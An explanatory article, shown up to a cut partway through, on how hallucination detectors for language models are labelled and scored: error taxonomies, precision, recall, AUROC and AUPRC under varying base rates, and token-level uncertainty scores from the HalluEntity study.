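# Detecting hallucinations in language models: entity errors, semantic fabrication and the measurement of detection rates

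## What a hallucination is and how a detector is scored

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word. Likely text is not always true, and models regularly produce statements that read well but are false, which researchers call *hallucinations*. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines the term as fluent, grammatical output that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support.

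A *detector* is a method that scores how likely a text, or part of it, is to be hallucinated. One detector might look up each cited reference in a library database. Another might ask the model the same question ten times and compare the answers. Developers often report the percentage of hallucinations their detector finds, but these percentages are hard to compare because they depend on what the testers counted as an error and what else was in the test set.

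### One biography, three errors

For concreteness, here is an invented example of what a model might write when someone asks for a short life of the mathematician Ada Lovelace:

> Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician and the only legitimate child of the poet Lord Byron. She wrote about Charles Babbage's proposed mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, in her book *Principles of the Thinking Engine*. In her youth she tutored Sophia De Morgan, who later became a social reformer. She died in London on 27 November 1854.

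Lovelace died in 1852 and wrote no book called *Principles of the Thinking Engine*. De Morgan was one of her tutors, not her pupil.

The date and the book title are *structured-entity errors*, hallucinations located in one checkable item such as a name, date, number or citation. A fact-checker can look up the item and replace or delete it. Real test data contain many of these errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives two examples from its benchmark. One response says that 19 EU states use the euro, but the annotation gives the correct figure as 20. Another includes a "chromoflare device", which never existed, in a list of important twentieth-century inventions.

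The tutoring sentence contains a different kind of error, a *relational error*. Both women existed and knew each other, so looking up their names turns up nothing wrong, but the connection the sentence states between them is false. Relational errors belong to a wider class, *semantic fabrication*, which covers hallucinations in free prose that lie in what the prose asserts and cannot be traced to a single item. It also includes invented motives and causes.

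Both class names are working labels rather than a settled taxonomy, and some errors could fit either class. An annotator could equally treat "Sophia De Morgan" as the wrong name for the person Lovelace tutored, which would make the relational error an entity error. Published classification schemes draw the line in different places. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) proposes reserving the word "hallucination" for *confident* errors. Under that definition, a model that wrote "she died around 1854, though this is uncertain" would have made a mistake but not hallucinated. The labelling rules described next do not exempt hedged errors.

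### True to a source, or true to the world

Whether a statement counts as false depends on what it is checked against. *Faithfulness* is agreement with a supplied source, such as an article the model is summarising, while *factuality* is agreement with the world. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), "hallucination" originally meant output that was not grounded in the input, but as models became more capable, the term expanded to include output that is untrue.

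An output can meet either standard and fail the other. Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, illustrate this with a news article that gives the title of a Taylor Swift album as *1988 (Taylor's Version)* instead of *1989*. A summary that copies the error is faithful to the article but false, while one that corrects it without comment is true but unfaithful.

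Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write both standards down as formulas for question answering, where the source is a set of short reference answers. Their rules work on each *claim* $c$ in the model's answer, meaning a short statement that carries one piece of information. Give every claim four marks, each of them 0 or 1: $S(c)$ is 1 if the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, $K(c)$ is 1 if the reference contradicts it, $V(c)$ is 1 if the claim is specific enough to check, and $T(c)$ is 1 if it is true. A label of 1 for the whole answer means "hallucinated", and in this notation the two labels are:

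$$\text{faithfulness label} = \max_{c}\,\big(1 - S(c)\big)$$

$$\text{factuality label} = \max_{c}\,\max\big(K(c),\; V(c)\,(1 - T(c))\big)$$

The faithfulness label is 1 if any claim in the answer lacks support in the reference. The factuality label is 1 only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific, checkable claim is untrue.

The two formulas give most answers the same label. Both give 0 to a correct answer with nothing added, and 1 to a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail added. They differ when a correct answer includes a *true* detail that the reference lacks. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model is asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and it names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The reference contains only the author's name, so the faithfulness formula labels the answer a hallucination even if the date is right.

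The factuality formula labels a claim hallucinated whenever the reference contradicts it, even if the claim is true, so the Swift summary that corrects 1988 to 1989 would be labelled hallucinated under both formulas. The factor $V(c)$ also restricts the check against the world to specific claims, for which Valjakka and colleagues give dates, names, numbers and assertions about entities as examples. A vague falsehood is therefore missed unless the reference contradicts it. So a labelling rule that aims at truth in general may still register structured-entity errors better than the looser kinds of semantic fabrication.

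Faithfulness is still a useful standard for summaries and for systems that answer from retrieved documents, where it is usually what people want to know. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) targets it for that reason. But a test set labelled for one standard can mislead when it is used as evidence about the other. The Lovelace biography came with no source, so factuality is the natural test. A tester who compared it with a single encyclopedia article would instead be measuring faithfulness to that article, and would mark down any true detail the article left out.

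### From scores to counts

Once the testers have their labels (the *ground truth*), the scoring itself is mechanical. Suppose a detector gives each named item in the biography a score between 0 and 1. The scores here are invented too:

| Item | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Principles of the Thinking Engine* | hallucinated | 0.91 |
| Sophia De Morgan | correct | 0.62 |
| 27 November 1854 | hallucinated | 0.55 |
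| Analytical Engine | correct | 0.31 |
| Lord Byron | correct | 0.12 |
| Charles Babbage | correct | 0.10 |
| London | correct | 0.08 |
| Ada Lovelace | correct | 0.03 |

To turn scores into decisions, someone has to pick a *threshold*, the score above which the detector flags an item. There are several rules for picking it. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three items. The book title and the date are *true positives* (TP), hallucinations that it flags. De Morgan's name is a *false positive* (FP), a correct item that it flags. The other five are *true negatives* (TN), correct items that it doesn't flag. If the threshold goes up to 0.6, the detector no longer flags the date, which becomes a *false negative* (FN), a hallucination that it misses.

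In this example, the detector flagged De Morgan's name, which appears in a false sentence. Perhaps it was responding to that relational error. But the labels apply to individual items, and the name is real, so the flag counts as a false positive.

Four measures come straight from these counts. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, list them for classifiers in general, and *HalluScan* (2026) uses precision, recall and F1 for hallucination detectors:

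$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

*Recall*, or the *detection rate*, is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of correct items that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are hallucinations, which is what matters to the person reviewing the flags. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

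With a threshold of 0.5, the detector has a recall of 100% on the biography, a false positive rate of 17% (one item in six), a precision of 67% and an F1 of 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.6, without changing the detector or the scores it assigns, lowers recall and precision to 50% and F1 to 0.50, while the false positive rate stays at 17%.

### Measures without a threshold

Because a detector's measured performance depends heavily on the threshold, researchers often report measures that average over all possible thresholds. The most common is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The biography has two hallucinated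 items and six correct ones, which makes twelve pairs. The book title scores higher than all six correct items and the date scores higher than five, so AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

*AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, instead averages the precision measured each time lowering the threshold flags another hallucination. From the top of the table down, precision is 1/1 at the book title and 2/3 at the date, which average to 0.83.

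McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two measures into matching form. In the notation used here, with $\pi$ for the *base rate* (the share of all items that are hallucinated) and $t$ for a threshold set at the score of a randomly chosen hallucinated item:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

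The denominator in the AUPRC formula is the share of all items that the detector flags at that threshold. It is small near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there lower AUPRC a lot. If De Morgan's name scored above both the book title and the date, AUROC would drop to 10/12 and AUPRC to 0.58. If instead the name stayed where it was and the date slid below "Analytical Engine", AUROC would again be 10/12, but AUPRC would drop only to 0.75. Both mistakes lower AUROC by the same amount, but the one at the top of the ranking lowers AUPRC much more.

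Researchers disagree about whether to prefer AUROC or AUPRC when hallucinations are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that plots based on the false positive rate can then mislead, and that precision-recall plots give a better idea of how a classifier will perform. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that AUPRC is more informative because hallucinated tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) are sparse. McDermott and colleagues reject the general rule. In their analysis, the choice depends on whether false alarms at high scores do more harm than false alarms at low ones, not on how rare hallucinations are. AUPRC suits a person who reads down a list of flags and stops when time runs out, because false alarms at high scores do more harm in that case. The case for AUPRC is weaker when comparing two detectors with no particular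 use in mind.

Another problem with AUPRC is that its chance level varies between datasets. Saito and Rehmsmeier show that a detector that guesses at random gets an AUPRC equal to the base rate, whereas its AUROC stays at 0.5. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about medical images, the detector RadFlag reached an AUPRC of 73% on the answers of the model MedGemma-4B. Random guessing would have done slightly better, because 76.5% of those answers were hallucinated. RadFlag's AUROC on the same model was 37%, well below the chance level of 50%.

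F1 drifts in the same way. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports simulations with purely random predictions, in which F1 rose to about 0.70 as positives came to dominate the test set. AUROC stayed near 0.5 on average, but individual runs could reach about 0.75 by chance when the classes were very unequal. An AUROC of 0.75 from one run on a test set with a handful of hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that a detector works.

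### The same detector with fewer errors to find

Precision also depends on the base rate, and this is probably the effect that misleads the most people in practice. For example, a detector with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate might run on two batches of 1,000 entities, one with 150 hallucinated entities and the other with only 10.

| | 150 hallucinated | 10 hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations caught | 105 | 7 |
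| Hallucinations missed | 45 | 3 |
| False alarms | 85 | 99 |
| Correct items passed | 765 | 891 |
| Precision | 55% | 7% |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 90% |

Slightly more than half of the detector's flags are correct in the batch with 150 hallucinations, but only about one in fifteen is correct in the batch with 10, even though recall and the false positive rate are the same in both columns. *Accuracy*, the share of all items that the detector gets right, is higher in the batch with 10, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 85% on the first batch and 99% on the second.

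The arithmetic behind the table is Bayes' rule:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

It is easier to see what's going on if one writes it as odds, that is, as true alarms per false alarm:

$$\frac{TP}{FP} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{FPR}} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The odds that a flag is right equal the detector's ratio of recall to false positive rate, here 7, multiplied by the batch's ratio of hallucinated to non-hallucinated entities, which is 150/850 in one case and 10/990 in the other. For a flag to be right half the time when 1% of entities are hallucinated, the detector's ratio would have to be 99, which at 70% recall means a false positive rate of about 0.7%.

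*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports this problem with detectors of fabricated citations. On the main split of the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the hallucinated references at a false positive rate of 5.0%, and GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% at a false positive rate of 41.1%. About 54% of the references in that split are hallucinated, so the formula gives a precision of roughly 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71% for GPT-5.1, which makes both look usable. At a base rate of 2%, which Kim and colleagues regard as realistic for a conference, precision falls to about 16% and 4%. In a batch of 1,000 references with 20 fakes, GPT-5.1 would catch about 17 of them and raise about 400 false alarms.

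The formula can rarely be checked against real deployments, because whoever runs a detector on unlabelled material doesn't know which flags are wrong. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, were able to check it in a setting unrelated to language. Their detector looked for sharp moves in the price of stock-index futures, and official calendars recorded which of the flagged moments were real economic announcements. They ran it on three pools of candidates, in which 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the candidates were real. The share of false detections was 0%, 9.0% and 81.7%, so precision on the third pool was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7%, while averaging the precision from the first two pools would have predicted 95.5%.

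Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the share of hallucinations in a pool, but they do depend on what the items are like. Huang and colleagues conclude that both rates carry over from one pool to another and precision does not, which is right if only the share of hallucinations changes. By their own counts, however, the detector's recall was 90% on the easiest pool and about two thirds on the others. The false positive rate can also rise if the correct items in the new pool are harder. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on a separate set of more recent papers, published after the model's training data ended.

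### What counts as one item

The base rate in turn depends on the unit of counting. In the Lovelace biography, two of the eight named items are hallucinated, or 25%. Three of its roughly ten claims are false, or about 30%, and three of its four sentences contain an error, or 75%. If the unit is the whole answer, the rate is 100%.

Recall also depends on the unit being scored. A detector that flags only the book title finds one of two hallucinations if the unit is the named item. It finds one of three if the unit is the sentence, because the tutoring sentence then counts too. Its recall is 100% if the unit is the whole answer.

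Published experiments use all of these units, and also *spans*, which are marked stretches of text of any length. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), each detector gives one score to each response. The token-level work mentioned earlier scores every word fragment, and its best detector reaches AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.90 on four benchmarks. Those figures pool tokens from incorrect responses only, so they exclude false alarms in fully correct responses. Comparing them with response-level AUROCs doesn't show which method is better.

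Base rates in real use can be confused in the same way. Kim and colleagues cite an audit by the company GPTZero, which found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, or 1.1% of *papers*. A paper may list dozens of references, most of them presumably sound even in the affected papers, so the rate of detected fabrications per *reference* must have been lower. If it was 0.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision at the error rates quoted above would be under 1%, not 16%. Interpreting a claim that a detector "finds 70% of hallucinations" therefore requires knowing its false positive rate, the base rate it will face, and whether the 70% refers to names, sentences or whole answers.

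## Where published taxonomies draw the line between entity errors and fabrication

A detection rate also depends on which errors the testers filed as entity errors and which as fabrications, and published schemes file the same sentence in different places. Four sentences are enough to show this:

1. Ada Lovelace died in 1854. (She died in 1852.)
2. Ada Lovelace wrote *Principles of the Thinking Engine*. (No such book exists.)
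3. Lise Meitner won the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. (Otto Hahn won it.)
4. Ada Lovelace stopped publishing because Charles Babbage resented the attention her work received. (Suppose that no source supports or contradicts this.)

Assume that a model wrote each sentence in answer to a plain question, with no source document and no hedging.

### Errors against the training data

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the text in the prompt, and treats factuality as a separate problem. If a web page in the training data wrongly gives 1854 as the year of Lovelace's death, a model that repeats the date has made a factual error but hasn't hallucinated.

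Bang and colleagues divide hallucinations into two classes. An *intrinsic hallucination* is inconsistent with the input. An *extrinsic hallucination* is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. Earlier surveys used "intrinsic" for output that contradicts a source document, as Alansari and Luqman still do, and "extrinsic" for output that cannot be verified from the source. An unsupported detail in a summary is therefore extrinsic in the older usage, but Bang and colleagues would probably call it intrinsic, because their intrinsic class includes statements that the input does not support.

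A definition based on training data is hard to apply because outsiders usually can't search that data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models trained on it. In a hand check of 500 claims from long answers, 5% could not be verified in Wikipedia. The benchmark counts unverifiable claims as hallucinations, even though other training data might support them. In practice, "1854" counts as a hallucination because Wikipedia gives 1852, and a factuality test would treat it the same way.

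The benchmark differs more from a standard factuality test in how it handles refusals. On short questions answerable from Wikipedia, GPT-4o refused 4% of the time and got 45% of its attempted answers wrong. Llama-3.1-405B got only 27% of its attempts wrong, but it refused 57% of the questions.

In another task, Bang and colleagues asked 13 models about species, medicines, businesses, events and products that do not exist, and counted a hallucination whenever a model treated one as real. GPT-4o did so for 66% of the species and medicine names, which the testers made by recombining real names, and for 19% of the invented businesses, events and products. These are error rates for models, not detectors. Because the testers supplied the names, the task doesn't measure how often a model makes one up itself.

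### One wrong fact, several, or something new

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, compare output with the world as well as with the input, and classify errors by their content. They trained a detector that names the type of error, marks the span and proposes a correction. Seven of their eleven types concern the instructions, the input or the output's own consistency. The other four concern facts:

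- A *factual recall error* is one wrong atomic fact. Their example is the answer "Barcelona" to a question about where the footballer Lionel Messi plays now.
- A *factual inference error* involves several facts that the output misinterprets or leaves incomplete, for instance by confusing two people or by reversing cause and effect.
- A *fabricated entity* is a new name, concept or object with no basis in the world, such as the "Sapphire Lattice", an underwater crystal network that supposedly makes tropical seas turquoise.
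- A *fictional attribution* is an invented claim or quotation about something real, which reliable sources cannot directly confirm or disprove.

The Messi example shows how much the two schemes differ. Bang and colleagues would not call "Barcelona" a hallucination if the model's training data ended while Messi still played there.

The boundaries between these types are not sharp. Under the annotator guidelines, an atomic fact can be a single entity or a single relationship, so the false claim that Meitner won a Nobel Prize would be a factual recall error. But the definition of a factual inference error mentions confusion between individuals, which also describes giving Hahn's prize to Meitner. The definition and guidelines also differ on fictional attribution. Under the definition, reliable sources cannot directly disprove the claim, but under the guidelines, careful analysis can refute it.

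### Errors that survive rewording

A third approach classifies errors by whether the model can be brought to answer correctly, regardless of the error's content. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) restricts hallucination to confident errors and divides them into two types, using terms from psychology. A *semantic illusion* is an error that the model avoids under at least one other wording of the same question. The name comes from experiments in which people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. A *confabulation* is an error that persists under every wording. Clinicians use the word for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive.

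The test works on a question $Q$ with a known answer. The testers vary the original prompt $c_0$ with paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings. If the answer to $c_0$ is not correct, the label depends on the answers under all conditions $c$, including $c_0$:

$$\text{label}(Q) = \begin{cases} \text{semantic illusion} & \text{if the answer is correct for some } c \\ \text{expressed uncertainty} & \text{if it is never correct, but uncertain for some } c \\ \text{confabulation} & \text{if it is wrong and confident for every } c \end{cases}$$

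Despite the name, a semantic illusion has no particular link to semantic fabrication. A wrong date or a wrong title can be a semantic illusion.

Kim, Gal and colleagues applied the test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of confabulations dropped to 4% and the share of expressed uncertainty rose to 32%.

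That drop points to a weakness in the labels. Suppose a model confidently answers "1854" to the original question, never gets the year right, and says "I don't know" to one variation of it. The rule assigns the question to expressed uncertainty, so the confident "1854" no longer counts as a hallucination. An "I don't know" to the original question, meanwhile, counts as a semantic illusion if some variation produces the right year. Neither classification fits the definition of hallucination as confident error.

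This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that existing detectors flag expressed uncertainty more often than hallucinations. When the labelling conditions included the "I don't know" instruction, seven detectors based on uncertainty estimates missed an average of 31% of the expressed-uncertainty cases, 36% of the semantic illusions and 50% of the confabulations. But the detectors received only the original question, and the model may have answered it confidently and wrongly in some of the cases labelled uncertain. Miss rates also varied widely between detectors, with standard deviations of 23 to 34 percentage points. The finding may be right, but these labels don't clearly establish it.

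The audit in the same paper is more useful for interpreting published detection rates. Kim, Gal and colleagues examined 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They found that 40% of the papers counted any factual error as a hallucination, 35% counted only confident or plausible errors, 21% counted unfaithfulness to a source, and 4% counted inconsistency within a response. According to the audit, the benchmarks HaluEval, HALoGEN and ERBench count any factual error, RAGTruth counts unfaithful output, and the medical benchmark MedHallu counts confident errors. The audit also puts HalluLens under any factual error, although Bang and colleagues explicitly exclude some factual errors. This classification may reflect how the benchmark scores answers in practice.

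Kim, Gal and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

### The four sentences side by side

None of these papers classifies the four sentences, so the table applies the published definitions to them.

| Sentence | Working label | Bang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Kim, Gal and colleagues |
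|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year of death | Structured-entity error | Extrinsic, unless the training data give 1854 | Factual recall error | Depends on the answers to rewordings |
| Invented book | Structured-entity error | Extrinsic, unless the training data mention the title | Fabricated entity | Depends on the answers to rewordings |
| Someone else's prize | Relational error | Extrinsic, unless the training data credit Meitner | Factual recall error or factual inference error | Depends on the answers to rewordings |
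| Unsupported cause | Semantic fabrication | Extrinsic, unless the training data suggest it | Probably fictional attribution | No label without a reference answer |

Only Xu and colleagues' scheme separates the sentences by their content. An annotator with a good encyclopedia could apply it, though some cases would be doubtful. Nobody could apply the other two schemes from the text alone, because they can label the same sentence differently depending on which model produced it.

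### Two questions behind one distinction

"Entity error or fabrication?" sounds like one question, but it mixes two. One is whether the error can be pinned to a short span, such as a name or a date. The other is whether the model altered a real fact or invented something. The answers are largely independent:

| | Alters a real fact | Invents something |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned to one item | Wrong year of death | Invented book, invented citation |
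| Spread over a statement | Someone else's prize | Unsupported cause |

The working label "structured-entity error" covers the top row. Xu and colleagues use "fact fabrication" for the right-hand column, since it includes both fabricated entities and fictional attributions. An invented citation belongs in both the row and the column, because it has an author, title and year that a checker can look up, and all of it is made up. If a study reports separate rates for "entity errors" and "fabrications", its choice of where to count such citations changes both rates.

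Each question also has unclear cases. One could correct the Meitner sentence by changing the person to Hahn, or by changing the prize to the Enrico Fermi Award, which Meitner did receive. The sentence is false, but there is no fact about which name is wrong. The other question is unclear for partly real citations, which alter a real reference by inventing part of it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that a system for scholarly questions often made up parts of otherwise valid references, including journal names, author details and the DOI, which identifies a publication.

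*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers with labelled errors, gives each erroneous span its own type. A wrong entity can therefore be labelled a factual contradiction and an invented source a factual fabrication, even in the same answer. This helps when the two errors occupy different words, but in the Meitner sentence the annotator still has to decide which words to mark.

### Detection rates by type

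Xu and colleagues report results for each type, so readers can see which of the two questions matters more for detection. Their test set has 2,248 items, half of them hallucinated. To make those, they had GPT-4o plant one error of a chosen type in a correct output, then checked and edited the results by hand. Their detector, HAD-14B, is a version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained on about 90,000 examples, most of them with errors planted the same way.

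This table uses a stricter definition of recall than the first section. An item counts as detected only if the detector assigns it the right error type, so labeling a factual inference error as a factual recall error is a miss. The last column gives F1 when the detector also receives text retrieved from Wikipedia.

| Type | Items | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
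| Factual recall error | 66 | 32% | 41% | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Factual inference error | 54 | 17% | 69% | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Fabricated entity | 74 | 74% | 90% | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Fictional attribution | 67 | 55% | 97% | 0.70 | 0.88 |

In the pooled items, the detector's accuracy at classifying errors depended more on whether the error was an invention than on its location. It correctly classified 65% of the inventions (fabricated entities and fictional attributions) but only 25% of the altered facts (recall and inference errors). The gap by location was smaller, with 54% of single-item errors classified correctly and 38% of the rest. That second comparison is rough, because a fictional attribution can be short and every planted error in the test set occupies a single marked span, however long.

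Recall on altered facts is low partly because the detector confuses the two factual error types. Xu and colleagues report that it also often labelled altered facts "no hallucination", which they attribute to small models' lack of background knowledge. This seems plausible, because a detector can't tell a wrong year from a right one unless it knows the answer, whereas a name like "Sapphire Lattice" looks odd even to a reader who knows little about the sea. If so, recall on fabricated entities may be high partly because GPT-4o's inventions are so fanciful, and more ordinary ones could be harder to catch.

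Retrieval helped least with factual recall errors, where F1 barely changed, even though a lookup seems like the obvious way to catch a single wrong fact. Perhaps the retrieved paragraphs were often about the right subject but lacked the particular fact. For a fabricated entity, finding no mention of the name may be enough to detect it.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. The F1 scores in the paper's table of results by type average 0.67 over all categories, but the main results table gives 0.76 for the same detector and test set, so the two tables can't describe the same set of predictions. The samples are also small. The 17% recall on factual inference errors is 9 items out of 54, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 29%. Still, the gap between altered and invented facts is probably too large to be noise.

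A gap of that size makes any single rate for structured-entity errors hard to interpret. Suppose 90% of the entity errors in a test set are fabricated entities and 10% are factual recall errors. At the rates in the table, HAD-14B would have a recall of about 70%. With the proportions reversed, its recall would be about 36%, even though the detector and the definition of a structured-entity error would be the same.

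### How finely to divide errors

The case for fine-grained types is that different errors need different checks. A checker can look up a date in a reference work or a book title in a catalogue, but a person or a model has to read the evidence to assess a claim about someone's motives. Retrieval also helps with some types of error more than others, which supports this argument.

Kim, Gal and colleagues make a similar argument about fixing errors. In their tests, methods based on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. This gap may be built in, since a semantic illusion is by definition an error that rewording can fix. They reply that the correction methods saw only the original question, which answers part of this objection. But questions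 that a model sometimes gets right are easier than questions it never gets right, so almost any method should show some gap.

The case against fine-grained types is that people apply them less reliably than broad ones. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators separated hallucinations from other errors, such as wrong answers that the model had hedged. Their Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. In a human audit of *HIVE* (2026), a detector whose categories include "factual error", "fabrication" and "unsupported", agreement was lower on the type of hallucination than on whether the answer was correct, so the paper reports accuracy on types only as a secondary measure.

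Two annotators judged whether each planted error in the HAD test set fitted its assigned type and met the other criteria, and they agreed on 80.56% of the items. Chance could account for much of this agreement, because the judgement was yes-or-no and most of the answers were yes. About 66% of the items passed. If that means both annotators accepted them, chance alone would produce agreement of roughly 63%, and kappa would be a bit under 0.5. Choosing freely among eleven types would presumably be harder than confirming an assigned type. However, some of the disagreements may have concerned the other criteria, such as whether the output contained a second error, rather than the type.

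Fixed taxonomies also fail to cover some errors. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of models answering questions about documents for journalists, started from a published taxonomy with categories such as misstated numbers and errors of time. It reports that some hallucinations fitted none of the categories and mostly ended up under "miscellaneous", so its author had to develop new types for journalism.

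For scoring detectors, it may be better for annotators to answer the two questions separately than to choose among many error types. They would mark whether the error is in one checkable item and whether anything real corresponds to it, with "unclear" allowed for both. An invented citation would then get a "yes" and a "no", so annotators would not have to agree on a single class for it, and a tester could report recall for each combination of answers. Annotators would still disagree about sentences like the one on Meitner's prize, but they could mark these "unclear", which would keep the disagreement from changing the rate for a whole class.

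## HalluEntity: uncertainty scores tested on labelled names, dates and phrases

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If models tend to be less certain when they make things up, these probabilities could reveal a hallucination without anyone checking a reference work. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *HalluEntity* on units of text as small as a name or a date. They built a dataset, also called HalluEntity, in which every unit has its own label, and used it to evaluate five detectors.

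### From checked claims to labelled words

HalluEntity's text comes from FActScore, an older dataset that includes biographies written by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). FActScore splits each biography into short claims and records whether the person's Wikipedia page supports each one. Yeh and colleagues dropped the cases where ChatGPT had refused to write a biography, which left 157 out of 183. GPT-4o then split each biography into units and transferred the claim labels onto them, and the researchers checked all its output by hand.

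The instructions to GPT-4o include a worked example about the actress Marianne McAndrew. Its first sentence says she "is an American actress and singer, born on November 21, 1942, in Cleveland, Ohio". The claim labels mark "actress" as supported, but not her nationality, her singing, or the date and place of birth. The example answer splits the sentence into 15 units and labels four as hallucinated: "American", "singer", the date and the place. The 11 units labelled correct include "is", "an", "and", two commas and the full stop.

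The dataset calls every unit an "entity", including ordinary phrases such as "strategic thinking". This is much broader than "structured-entity error", which covers names, dates, numbers and citations, and it lowers the base rate of hallucination. In the McAndrew sentence, four of the 15 units are hallucinated (27%), but the rate would be four in six (67%) if only the units that carry real information were counted. The full dataset has 18,785 units with an average length of 1.63 words, and 15% of them are hallucinated. An average biography has 120 units, and about 18 of them are hallucinated.

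The labelling rule also turns some relational errors into entity errors. When several claims share a sentence pattern, GPT-4o labels the words that differ between them. Otherwise it picks the most informative units in the sentence and gives them the claim's label. Under this rule, the false claim that Ada Lovelace tutored Sophia De Morgan would probably make "Sophia De Morgan" a hallucinated unit, even though De Morgan existed. The detector in the first section flagged her name, which would then count as a true positive instead of a false alarm.

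Yeh and colleagues report that GPT-4o labelled a random subset very consistently across three runs, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.98 on the units it split the same way each time. Their hand check of the whole dataset also changed few labels. But these figures mostly measure how reliably GPT-4o copied FActScore's claim labels, and are weak evidence that those labels were right. Wikipedia leaves out many true details about people's lives, and FActScore counts those as unsupported. When GPT-4o marked a unit correct against FActScore's label, Yeh and colleagues searched Google and changed the label if needed. This search could only catch mistakes where GPT-4o disagreed with FActScore.

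### Five scores for a token

Yeh and colleagues gave the finished biographies to 17 open-weight models, which they call *proxies*, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each token, given the text before it. The detectors use these probabilities instead of ChatGPT's own.

To check that proxies are a reasonable substitute, HalluEntity generated biographies with three small open models and compared each model's scores with those of other open models. For log-likelihood, the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.98. This is encouraging, but ChatGPT wasn't one of the three. Correlations over all tokens could also be high simply because "of" is easier to predict than a surname, whichever model is used. For this purpose, the models' scores need to mark the same surnames as doubtful.

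Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th token and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ for its probability given the earlier tokens. The simplest score, *likelihood*, is the negative log-probability of the token that actually appears:

$$y_i = -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

*Entropy* ignores which token appears and measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$y_i = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i})$$

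*Claim-conditioned probability* (CCP) is designed to count only the alternatives that would change the meaning. A second model classifies each of the ten most likely tokens at a position as entailing the original wording, contradicting it or doing neither. The score is the negative log of the entailing tokens' share of the total probability of the entailing and contradicting tokens. If a model splits its probability between "film" and "movie", CCP should be low, whereas a split between "1941" and "1942" should raise it.

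*SAR* ("shifting attention to relevance") multiplies the likelihood score by a measure of how much the token matters. This measure is how far the sentence's embedding (a vector that represents its meaning) moves when the token is deleted.

*Focus* is the most elaborate of the five:

$$y_i = \mathbb{1}[x_i \in \mathcal{K}]\,\big(h_i + \gamma\, p_i\big)$$

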